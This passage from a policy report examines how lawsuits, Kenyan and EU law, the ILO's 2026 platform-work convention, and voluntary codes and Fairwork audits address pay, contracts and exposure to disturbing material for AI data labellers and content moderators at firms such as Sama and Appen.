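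Even the amount at stake is uncertain. ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* says the group of 185 wants $1.6 billion, but Majorel's lawyer told the appeal judges that each member was claiming a million shillings, or about $1.4 million in total. The larger figure may come from a different Kenyan lawsuit, in which a human rights group and two Ethiopian researchers want Meta to create a fund of 1.6 billion for victims of hateful posts.

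#### A claim about labelling for AI

The lawsuit closest to AI data work is much newer. Muthoni reported in August 2026 that 30 former Sama workers had sued Meta and Sama, partly over labelling recordings from Meta's smart glasses. One of them, called MAE in the court papers, says all the material he received on his first day was sexual, although his job description hadn't mentioned this. He also says that some of the material showed children aged 13 to 18, and that when he protested, Sama gave him a non-disclosure agreement to sign.

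The workers want the court to declare the agreement void. This matters for the rest of their case because they have attached links to about a dozen recordings to show the judge what they had to watch, and the agreement probably covers those recordings.

According to Muthoni, the claimants want 3.6 billion shillings in total, or 100 million (about $770,000) each. These figures don't match, because 100 million each for 30 people would be 3 billion. All of the claims are still allegations.

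A victory for either group could affect AI developers, depending on the court's reasons. If the court bases liability on control over the work, a developer that supplies the labelling tool, sets accuracy targets and audits the labels would be more likely to be liable than one that buys finished labels. This could discourage developers from getting involved in how suppliers treat workers. OpenAI, for example, would look less like an employer if it never asked Sama about counselling. Basing liability on control makes sense when a client runs the work day to day, but it shouldn't reward a client for knowing less about how its suppliers treat people.

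### A Kenyan bill to protect clients

While these cases were in court, Kenyan politicians proposed the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill of 2024, which would make an outsourcing firm, rather than its client, answerable for workers' claims.

Thirty-five technology workers, including content moderators and ride-hailing drivers, challenged the bill in court. They argued that the Senate hadn't consulted the public, and asked the court to stop the National Assembly from considering the bill. The workers say Kenya's president announced on 9 December 2024 that he would change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya tech workers challenge bill that prioritizes foreign investment over worker rights*. The majority leader confirmed that technology companies had threatened to withdraw their investments unless the bill passed.

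The threat resembles London and Zollman's auction, except that a government offers immunity from lawsuits instead of a lower price. Kenya may well gain jobs this way, but workers would lose their claim against the company most able to compensate them.

It's unclear whether the bill has become law. Even if it has, it might not help Meta in the existing cases, because new rules on liability don't usually apply to earlier events.

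### Due diligence laws in Europe

Due diligence laws require large companies to look for abuses among their subsidiaries and suppliers and to act on what they find. These laws apply even when the company does not employ the people at risk, so a company that fails to look for abuses breaks the law and cannot plead ignorance as a defence.

France's 2017 duty of vigilance law covers companies that, with their subsidiaries, have at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide. They must publish and carry out a plan that maps serious risks to human rights, health and safety. The plan must cover subsidiaries and regular subcontractors.

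If a company doesn't comply, a trade union or campaign group can send it a formal notice and, after three months, ask a court to order it to comply. People who were harmed can also claim damages, but they must show that the company's failure caused the harm. In December 2023 a Paris court ordered the postal company La Poste to improve its risk map and its checks on subcontractors, but refused to dictate most of the specific measures its union wanted.

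#### The notice to Teleperformance over Kenya

In September 2026, the French union CGT and two Kenyan organisations sent Teleperformance such a notice about AI workers as well as content moderators at its Kenyan subsidiary (Laleix, 2026, *Une multinationale française mise en accusation par plusieurs associations*, Radio France Internationale).

Mutemi told Laleix that Teleperformance recruits foreigners for their language skills and tells immigration officials that the recruits are coming for training. She says that many of them end up without legal status and are afraid to complain, and that she has emails to support her account. Anthony Kimani of the Data Labelers Association described heavy surveillance, anti-union practices and a lack of psychological support. Teleperformance didn't answer Laleix's questions. The three months end in mid-December 2026, so no court has examined the claims.

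Laleix writes that this is the first time anyone in Europe has challenged a data company over its subsidiary. Teleperformance had already received a vigilance notice in 2019, when the French legal organisation Sherpa and UNI Global Union, an international federation of unions, demanded that it strengthen its procedures. The company replied that it was preparing a better plan, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Formal notice sent to Teleperformance re compliance with duty of vigilance law*.

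In April 2020, UNI Global Union complained to the French National Contact Point, a government body that handles complaints about multinationals but can't force them to act. The Contact Point recommended that Teleperformance improve its due diligence and its contact with workers' representatives. UNI and the company later reached a global agreement. UNI's *Implementation agreement with Teleperformance in Kenya sets path for organizing* describes how this led to a local deal giving a union access to workplaces in Kenya.

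The Teleperformance example suggests that a notice can be useful without a court case, although other pressure on the company may have mattered more. The new complaint about anti-union practices in Kenya suggests that the local deal hasn't settled the matter.

The French law can make a French outsourcing group responsible for its Kenyan subsidiary, but it doesn't reach an American client such as OpenAI. Majorel has belonged to the Teleperformance group since 2023, according to La Brèche's *Face aux contenus traumatisants, les modérateurs de TikTok se rebiffent* (2026), which describes a wave of lawsuits against it by TikTok moderators in Barcelona. A similar notice could therefore cover Majorel. Sama's workers couldn't use this law because its parent company was Californian.

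#### The weakened EU directive

The European Union's due diligence directive, adopted in 2024, applies to American companies that sell enough in Europe. It covers suppliers that help develop a company's product or service, which should include people who label training data. The rights it protects include safe working conditions and an adequate living wage.

The EU then delayed and narrowed the directive, in amendments that negotiators agreed in December 2025 and that became law in early 2026.

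| | 2024 version | Amended version |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million turnover | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion turnover |
| Other companies covered | Over €450 million turnover in the EU | Over €1.5 billion turnover in the EU |
| Companies must comply | In stages, from 2027 to 2029 | From July 2029 |
| Maximum fine | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |
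| Workers' right to damages | EU-wide rule | Left to national law |

Meta, Google, Microsoft and Teleperformance are large enough to remain covered, though many smaller AI developers no longer are. Most outsourcing firms are too small to have duties of their own, but a large client must still check how those firms treat their workers.

The last row probably matters most to a labeller in Nairobi. Under the 2024 version, a worker could have relied on the EU's liability rule even if the harm happened abroad. Without that provision, European courts normally apply the law of the country where the damage occurred. A Kenyan who sued Meta in Ireland would therefore probably have to rely on Kenyan law, and a Kenyan law that protected clients could defeat the claim in Europe too.

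### The ILO's convention on platform work

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards. On 12 June 2026 it adopted the *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), known as Convention 193, by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Each country has four voting delegates, two for its government and one each for employers and workers. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that the United States voted against the convention and Britain abstained.

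The vote alone doesn't bind anyone. Countries have to ratify the convention, and it comes into force 12 months after the ILO has registered two ratifications, so it can't be in force anywhere before June 2027. The ILO's 2019 convention on violence and harassment took two years to come into force. At that pace, this one would come into force in mid-2028.

#### Platform, intermediary or neither

Human Rights Watch says the convention covers data labelling and content moderation. It does cover this work when it is done through platforms such as Remotasks, but it is less clear whether it covers the staff of outsourcing firms.

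Article 1 defines a digital labour platform as a company that uses digital technology and automated decision-making to organise or facilitate paid work, whether online or in a particular place. An intermediary is a company that supplies a platform worker's labour, either through contracts with both the platform and the worker or as part of a subcontracting chain between them. The table applies these definitions to four arrangements.

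| Arrangement | Probable result |
|---|---|
| People find and complete tasks on Remotasks | Remotasks is a platform |
| An outsourcing firm's staff do tasks on another company's platform | The firm is an intermediary |
| An outsourcing firm's own software assigns tasks and scores its staff | The firm may be a platform |
| Human managers assign a client's tasks to office staff | The convention probably doesn't apply |

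Sama's work for OpenAI could fall under either of the last two rows, depending on how much decision-making Sama's software automated. Sama could be an intermediary only if there was also a platform, and a client that simply orders labels doesn't seem to be one. Some clients do more, such as Meta, whose moderators worked in its own software. A court might conclude from this that Meta organised their work, but the definition seems intended for platforms that connect workers with someone else who wants the service.

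Ordinary labour law still protects an outsourcing firm's employees even if the convention doesn't cover them. But a firm could try to avoid the convention by shifting decisions from its software to human managers. Governments may also exclude "limited categories" of platforms or workers after consulting unions and employers.

#### The right to stop dangerous work

Article 4 requires governments to prevent work-related accidents, diseases and other injuries to the health of platform workers, including the self-employed. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, calls covering the self-employed a major advance because the ILO's earlier safety rules were more closely tied to employment. He is a labour lawyer who advised the workers' side during the negotiations, so his readings of ambiguous passages tend to favour workers.

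Article 5 gives platform workers the right to leave a situation if they reasonably believe it presents "an imminent and serious danger to their life or health". They must tell the platform without delay and should not suffer "undue consequences". De Stefano thinks this protects an online worker who stops viewing harmful content.

The word "imminent" makes that uncertain. A delivery rider in a storm faces an obvious danger within the next few minutes, but PTSD can take months to develop and may not result from any single passage. A labeller already having panic attacks would have a stronger case than one who wants to avoid them. It's also unclear whether losing pay for an unfinished task counts as an undue consequence. A government that ratified the convention could settle both points by giving labellers an explicit right to refuse disturbing material and receive other work at the same rate.

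#### Who gets a minimum wage

Article 10 requires that all platform workers be paid what they are due in full and on time. But if a platform's terms let a client reject work without paying, the worker may be owed nothing for it. Article 15 helps a little, because a worker can request a review, which must involve a person, of an automated decision that withholds money or closes an account.

Only workers in an employment relationship have a right to the minimum wage. Governments only have to "give consideration" to extending it to other workers. Most data workers on platforms count as self-employed, so they would not have this main protection on pay unless they were really employees. Article 9 requires governments to decide whether workers are employees mainly by the facts of the work, not by what the contract calls them.

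The convention entitles even employees only to the applicable minimum wage, "if any", and no minimum wage in Kenya formally covers data labelling. It therefore sets no common wage floor, so a country could ratify it and still underbid others by keeping the lowest wages in the industry.

#### Which law applies and who has the duties

Under Article 19, the law of the country where the work is done should "preferably" govern a platform worker's terms, but governments can provide otherwise, and "contractual arrangements" also count. De Stefano argues that this doesn't let a platform simply choose a convenient law in its terms of use, because another article guarantees workers easy access to effective remedies. But the employers' and workers' spokespersons negotiated the wording in private, so little on record shows what they meant.

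Using local law would help a Kenyan worker who would otherwise have to bring a $50 claim in a California court. It would help less if local law were weaker than the law in the platform's own country. De Stefano thinks the word "preferably" leaves room to apply the more favourable of the two.

Under Article 24, a government that allows intermediaries must decide which duties belong to them and which to the platform. The article doesn't specify how to divide the duties or mention the client. Client duties could come only from Article 4, which requires governments to specify the safety responsibilities of platforms, workers and "other relevant actors". An AI developer that selects disturbing material could reasonably count as one. The ILO had planned separate, detailed guidance that might have settled this, but the negotiators ran out of time to finish it.

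A government could therefore comply with Article 24 by giving every duty to the intermediary, even one with hardly any money. Joint liability would protect workers better because they could claim unpaid wages or compensation from either the client or the intermediary, and the two companies could settle who should bear the cost. The client would also have a reason to check its supplier's finances and working conditions before signing a contract. Joint liability would raise the price of data work somewhat, and clients might prefer a few large suppliers that seemed less likely to fail. But workers wouldn't have to prove that the client was secretly their employer, the question that has kept the Kenyan moderators in court since 2022.

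## Voluntary standards and their results

Governments may take years to write joint liability into law or ratify the ILO's convention on platform work. Until they do, most data workers depend on standards that companies adopt voluntarily. A few of these standards are addressed to clients, but most bind only the outsourcing firm.

### Guidance for the people who order the work

The Partnership on AI is a non-profit whose members include AI companies and campaign groups. It wrote its guidance for the client's own staff because, as Partnership on AI (2022) puts it, their choices have "an important influence on the working conditions" of the people who label data. A form for comments on the guidance, *Feedback on PAI’s Guidelines and Resources to Improve Conditions*, lists five guidelines:

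- pay everyone above the local living wage
- run a pilot before the main project
- choose workers suited to the task
- give them verified instructions or training materials
- set up clear and regular communication

The pilot matters for pay as well as quality, because timing the task lets a client check whether a rate per item adds up to a living wage. Clients are also supposed to collect workers' feedback and adjust the project. None of the five guidelines specifically covers disturbing material.

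According to Partnership on AI, DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) helped develop the guidelines and adopted them throughout the organisation. The two organisations published a case study alongside *PAI and DeepMind Collaborate to Develop Tools for Sourcing Enriched Data Responsibly*, but it is their own account. There seems to be no published independent check on what DeepMind's data workers earn.

Google's supplier code, which also covers its parent company Alphabet and their subsidiaries, requires only the wages that local law mandates. A DeepMind team that follows the guidance must ensure workers receive a living wage, but a firm labeling data for another part of Google can comply with the code by paying the legal minimum, where there is one.

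### Fairwork's principles

Fairwork, run from Oxford and Berlin, scores outsourcing firms out of ten on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Each area is worth two points, and a firm can earn the second only if it has earned the first. Researchers read company documents and interview managers and workers, then show the firm a provisional score. The firm can submit more evidence or change its policies before the score becomes final. A firm may miss a point because Fairwork lacked evidence rather than because the firm broke the rule.

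The current principles, which Fairwork (2025) introduced on 10 November 2025, are stricter about disturbing content. A firm that handles it must either provide safeguards, such as limits on exposure, confidential counselling and reassignment without penalty, or turn the project down. Firms may not use confidentiality agreements to stop workers from reporting dangers, seeking help or organising. However, the new version is weaker on severance. The old one called for severance pay when a firm didn't renew a contract, but the new one mentions only redundancy. This is a loss for people on short contracts, who usually lose their jobs through non-renewal.

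These principles apply to employees. Fairwork rates online platforms separately. In its 2025 ratings of 16 platforms, it found widespread failure to meet basic standards, according to Workplace Insight's *Online gig economy is failing*.

### What moderators and labellers ask for

Content moderators from nine countries formed a global union alliance in Nairobi in April 2025 (UNI Global Union, *Content moderators launch first-ever global alliance, demand safe working conditions*, 2025). Two months later the alliance called on companies including Meta, Alphabet, TikTok and OpenAI to adopt mental health protections throughout their supply chains.

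UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* draws on a survey of 206 moderators and interviews with more than 40. Its eight protocols are the most demanding of the voluntary standards covered here. They limit exposure to the worst content to one hour a day and five hours a week, and rule out quotas for it. They also call for therapists who are independent of the employer, permanent contracts, and 24 months of support after a worker leaves.

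UNI compares the exposure limit to practice in the emergency services, but it cites no study showing that one hour is safe and two are not. The limit would also change how firms staff projects. If every hour of OpenAI's project in Nairobi had counted as exposure to the worst content, a limit of five hours a week would have required about 120 people over 20 weeks instead of three dozen. Each person would have read far less of this content, but more people would have read some of it, and Sama would have needed other work for the rest of their week.

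In Kenya, the African Content Moderators Union wants collective bargaining, and the Data Labelers Association objects to surveillance and anti-union practices. Both want bargaining power as well as better rules, because a union can enforce an agreement after an audit ends.

### What developers require of their suppliers

OpenAI (2026) has the most detailed public code, which it updated on 15 October 2026. Its section on human data work covers labelling, red-teaming and rating answers. Suppliers must tell applicants about psychologically unsafe tasks, offer rotation or exposure limits, and let workers decline such tasks without retaliation. Suppliers may not require unpaid work or an excessive pace. Workers can report problems directly to OpenAI, anonymously if they like.

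These rules address much of what Sama's labellers complained about. But the code sets no numerical limit on exposure and requires only the legal minimum wage. It protects workers who decline a task from losing "legally owed pay", which might not include a discretionary bonus or the fee for an unfinished task on a platform.

Anthropic's contract with vendors that supply crowd workers, as quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, requires them to meet "minimum expectations" on wellbeing and to "consider" best practices. Stanford's researchers, who grade developers on what they disclose, found significant information about these protections but none about pay, so they gave Anthropic no point for its treatment of data workers. Under their rules, a developer would get the point for admitting that it knows nothing about its workers' conditions. That is a reasonable way to grade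 openness, but it gives developers credit without requiring them to find out what the conditions are.

The table compares five of the standards.

| | Partnership on AI | Fairwork | UNI Global Union | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay floor | Above living wage | Minimum wage; living wage for second point | Living wage | Legal minimum | Legal minimum |
| Exposure limits | No separate guideline | "Reasonable limits" | 1 hour a day, 5 a week | Rotation or limits, no number | None specific to content |
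| Mental health care | No separate guideline | Confidential counselling | 24-hour support, independent therapists | Confidential support "where needed" | None specific |
| Consent and opt-out | Clear instructions and a channel for concerns | Warning before a project; reassignment without penalty | Explicit job description; reassignment without penalty | Disclosure when recruiting; right to decline tasks | Written terms that state the nature of the work |
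| Contract length | No separate guideline | As long as the project; permanent option after three years | Permanent | None | None |
| Freedom to organise | No separate guideline | Willingness to bargain with a union | Union recognition and bargaining | Yes, consistent with local law | Yes, within local law |
| Aftercare | No separate guideline | None specified | 24 months | None | None |
| Who checks | The client itself | Fairwork | Elected safety committees and unions | OpenAI or its agents | Google |

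Only UNI specifies an exposure limit or a period of aftercare, and no developer in the table includes either figure in its public code. The developers check their own suppliers, and neither code commits them to publishing the results.

### Two audits of Sama

Fairwork has audited Sama twice. *Fairwork AI Ratings 2023* reports the first audit, for which Cant, Ustek Spilda and colleagues (2023) visited three of the company's offices in Kenya and Uganda and interviewed 46 people. Sama initially appeared to meet none of the ten thresholds. Many workers were on contracts of one or three months, and they described unpaid overtime, sexual harassment and a "culture of fear". Sama then made or promised 24 changes and ended up with 5 out of 10, with some of those points given for promises.

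At the follow-up, Fairwork (2025) couldn't confirm that Sama had kept seven of the 24. It gave points only for changes already in place, and Sama's score fell to 3. Fairwork also assessed Appen's office in the Philippines over the same period.

| | Sama, 2023 | Sama, 2025 | Appen, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Conditions | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Contracts | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Management | 0 | 0 | 2 |
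| Representation | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total out of 10 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Fairwork found that some conditions at Sama had improved, and the score fell partly because Fairwork refused to count promises. The lower score therefore doesn't mean that conditions got worse. Fairwork also had less access for the second audit. Sama agreed to take part but didn't allow site visits or a survey of all its staff, so Fairwork found its 32 interviewees through unions, other contacts and a public call. People with complaints were probably more likely to respond.

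Sama made or promised another 22 changes during the second audit. It removed a contract clause that had let managers demand extra hours without extra pay, and it began counting meetings and wellness sessions as paid time. In August 2025 it raised its lowest salary in Kenya by about 2%, to 30,805 shillings ($238) a month. Agents on the OpenAI project had earned about the same amount three years earlier, including their bonus for explicit material.

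Sama called this a living wage, but Fairwork objected that the calculation left out the cost of feeding a worker's dependents. One interviewee described living "hand to mouth". Sama also hadn't kept its promise to make one-year contracts the default, although it now matched contracts to the length of projects. Nobody had a permanent contract, even after years of service. Workers still spent unpaid time on the "bench" between contracts, and Sama paid no severance when it let a contract lapse.

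The company had adopted a policy on freedom of association but recognised no union. Workers said that when they asked for higher pay or shorter hours, managers told them they could quit.

Another reform could backfire. Sama now sets daily targets automatically from the team's average performance. If workers speed up because they fear for their contracts, the average rises, and everyone's target may rise too.

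Fairwork's scoring is also open to question. Interviewees reported that unpaid overtime continued, but Fairwork gave Sama the point for paying the minimum wage after the company rewrote its overtime policy. Fairwork accepted the new policy as sufficient evidence, although a policy doesn't show that managers will follow it.

Some of Sama's reforms were unfinished when Fairwork finalized Sama's score in October 2025, including a safeguard to keep workers' complaints from affecting their contract renewals. Because Sama is closing, nobody will find out whether those reforms would have worked.

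Both audits took place after Sama stopped moderating content in March 2023. They are good evidence about Sama's contracts and management, but not about how it would have protected people who read descriptions of abuse.

### Appen's programme for moderators

Appen is a better test of that, because some of its workers in the Philippines moderate explicit material. Fairwork (2025) visited its office there, which had about 1,400 data workers, collected 129 survey responses and conducted 14 interviews.

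Appen started a wellness programme for moderators in November 2024. It includes ten extra days of paid leave a year, a mental health assessment before the job and check-ins three times a year. Candidates try 20 sample tasks before they start. Moderators can ask to change projects, but many feel they have to accept what is available. A tool blurs images, though Appen acknowledged that workers have "no choice" but to remove the blur when they can't otherwise judge an image.

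Moderators can use the counselling service for two weeks after they leave, a period Fairwork compared unfavourably with UNI's 24 months. This limit will exclude many of the people whose symptoms appear later.

Fairwork still gave Appen no points for conditions, partly because of the pressure to meet targets. On some projects, software counts workers as idle after two minutes without activity. One annotator said workers ask a colleague to click their mouse while they go to the toilet. Workers in their first year also have no paid leave, so those who fall ill make up the time on their days off.

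Sama got a point for conditions and Appen didn't, but this is weak evidence that Sama was the safer employer. Appen gave researchers access, and researchers who can survey a whole office will find more problems. If clients compared only the scores, firms would have a reason to refuse access. Audits of subcontractors depend even more on the firm's cooperation. For GPAI's *Fairwork AI Ratings 2024/5* (2025), a report on the Bulgarian firm Humans in the Loop, researchers reached the subcontractors because the firm put them in touch.

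### How a price or deadline can defeat a code

In a hypothetical order, a client wants 60,000 passages labelled in 20 working days and pays 40 cents for each, or $24,000 in total. The outsourcing firm assigns 30 people, who each label 100 passages a day. Wages and overheads come to $30 per person per day, so the job costs the firm $18,000 and it makes $6,000.

If the firm adopted a code that limited each person to 50 passages a day, it would need 60 people to meet the deadline. Its costs would double to $36,000, and it would lose $12,000. The client would have to pay 60 cents a passage for the firm to break even. Extending the deadline wouldn't lower the cost, because 30 people working for 40 days cost the same as 60 people working for 20. If the client wouldn't pay more, the firm could turn down the order, break the code or have its workers do the extra hours unpaid.

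Audits have found workers under pressure from client demands. A worker in Uganda told Cant and colleagues that she had worked seven days a week for over a year "due to client demand", while her daily target rose from 500 tasks to 800. A worker at Appen said managers answer complaints about workload with "The client is the client; they pay us".

Clients' power to withdraw work also affects workers' contracts. An outsourcing firm can't safely promise two years of work if its client promises only one month. When Sama promised one-year contracts in 2023, it made an exception for projects it had good reason to think a client would cut short. When Appen's clients run out of tasks, its workers go on "mandatory time off" without pay. Appen said this usually lasts no more than a week, but one annotator recalled it lasting months.

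Clients can undermine safety measures too. UNI found that technology companies largely decide the tools, rules and performance targets that moderators work with. Moderators had to turn off blurring to see the details they needed for precise labels, and many left it off to meet their targets. At another workplace, two moderators could switch off the worst content, but then they got few or no tasks and weren't paid for that time.

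OpenAI's code forbids an excessive pace of work, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to a price, a realistic deadline or a notice period. In Partnership on AI's *Responsible Sourcing Across the Data Supply Line*, data firms say they would love buyers to have "realistic expectations when they set the price and terms of tasks". A better code would also bind the client, requiring it to cover any costs added by the limits on work.

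Fairwork has launched a certification scheme for clients that write its standards into their contracts with suppliers. The scheme places responsibility on the client, which pays for the work. But a client can earn the first badge, "Fairwork Onboard", while it is still mapping its suppliers and assessing risks, before it has made any improvements. Only the second badge, "Fairwork Endorsed", requires improvements that a follow-up audit has confirmed.

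### Why Sama's B Corp status didn't help

Sama's history suggests that early certification can mislead clients. Sama was the first data annotation company to become a B Corp, a status that the non-profit B Lab gives to companies for their social and environmental performance. But when Fairwork first examined Sama, which was already certified, it found no evidence that the company met any of Fairwork's ten thresholds.

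Sama's ethical reputation rested largely on "impact sourcing", the practice of hiring people who had been poor or shut out of formal jobs. The practice has a real benefit, and the randomised trial in Nairobi provides partial evidence for it. But impact sourcing does not address how the work affects the people hired. A company can hire poor people, pay them more than they earned before and still give them descriptions of child abuse to read without adequate support.

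Head office was also a poor source of information. Sama's senior managers told Fairwork they hadn't known how common one-month contracts were. If that is true, a certifier relying on their answers would have missed the problem too. Workers could have reported it, but only if they trusted the certifier to protect them from managers who could let their contracts lapse.

Cant and colleagues write that Sama's ethical reputation was a significant factor in winning investment and clients. A client that trusts a supplier's B Corp status may ask fewer questions. This may be why OpenAI was mistaken about the labellers' pay, although there is no evidence that Sama's B Corp status was the reason.

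### Duties that the standards leave out

Research ethics would require an independent committee to approve a risky task before anyone started it. None of the standards in the table seems to require this. Sama created an "ethics guild" in 2022 that reviewed new projects and led the company to reject some. This was a useful step, but the guild was not independent, because Sama had set it up and stood to lose income from the projects it rejected. UNI's elected safety committees would be more independent of management, but their main role is to inspect work already under way.

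The standards also rarely address whether a person needs to see the material. They call for blurring, breaks and rotation, but don't require the client to show that software or existing labels would be inadequate. Only the client can judge this, because it knows how accurate the filter has to be.

The voluntary standards also omit compensation for injury. UNI's 24 months of support would help a former worker get therapy but wouldn't replace lost wages. Appen obtains consent from moderators through what Fairwork calls a "waiver/consent form". It isn't clear what, if anything, they waive. Research sponsors, by contrast, may not ask participants to give up their right to compensation. According to Context's *'Bosses see us as machines'*, American moderators had to sue Meta before it paid them $52 million in a 2020 settlement.

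Fairwork requires workers' consent each time a firm extends their contract, and OpenAI's code lets them decline tasks outside the agreed work. Neither requires the employer to seek consent again if the material becomes more severe during a contract, which reportedly happened in Nairobi.

The standards provide little information about how often the work makes people ill. UNI wants employers to track health outcomes and publish safety assessments, but none of the standards in the table requires anyone to track workers' health after they leave and publish the results. Without those results, nobody can tell whether UNI's limit of one hour a day is too strict or too lax.
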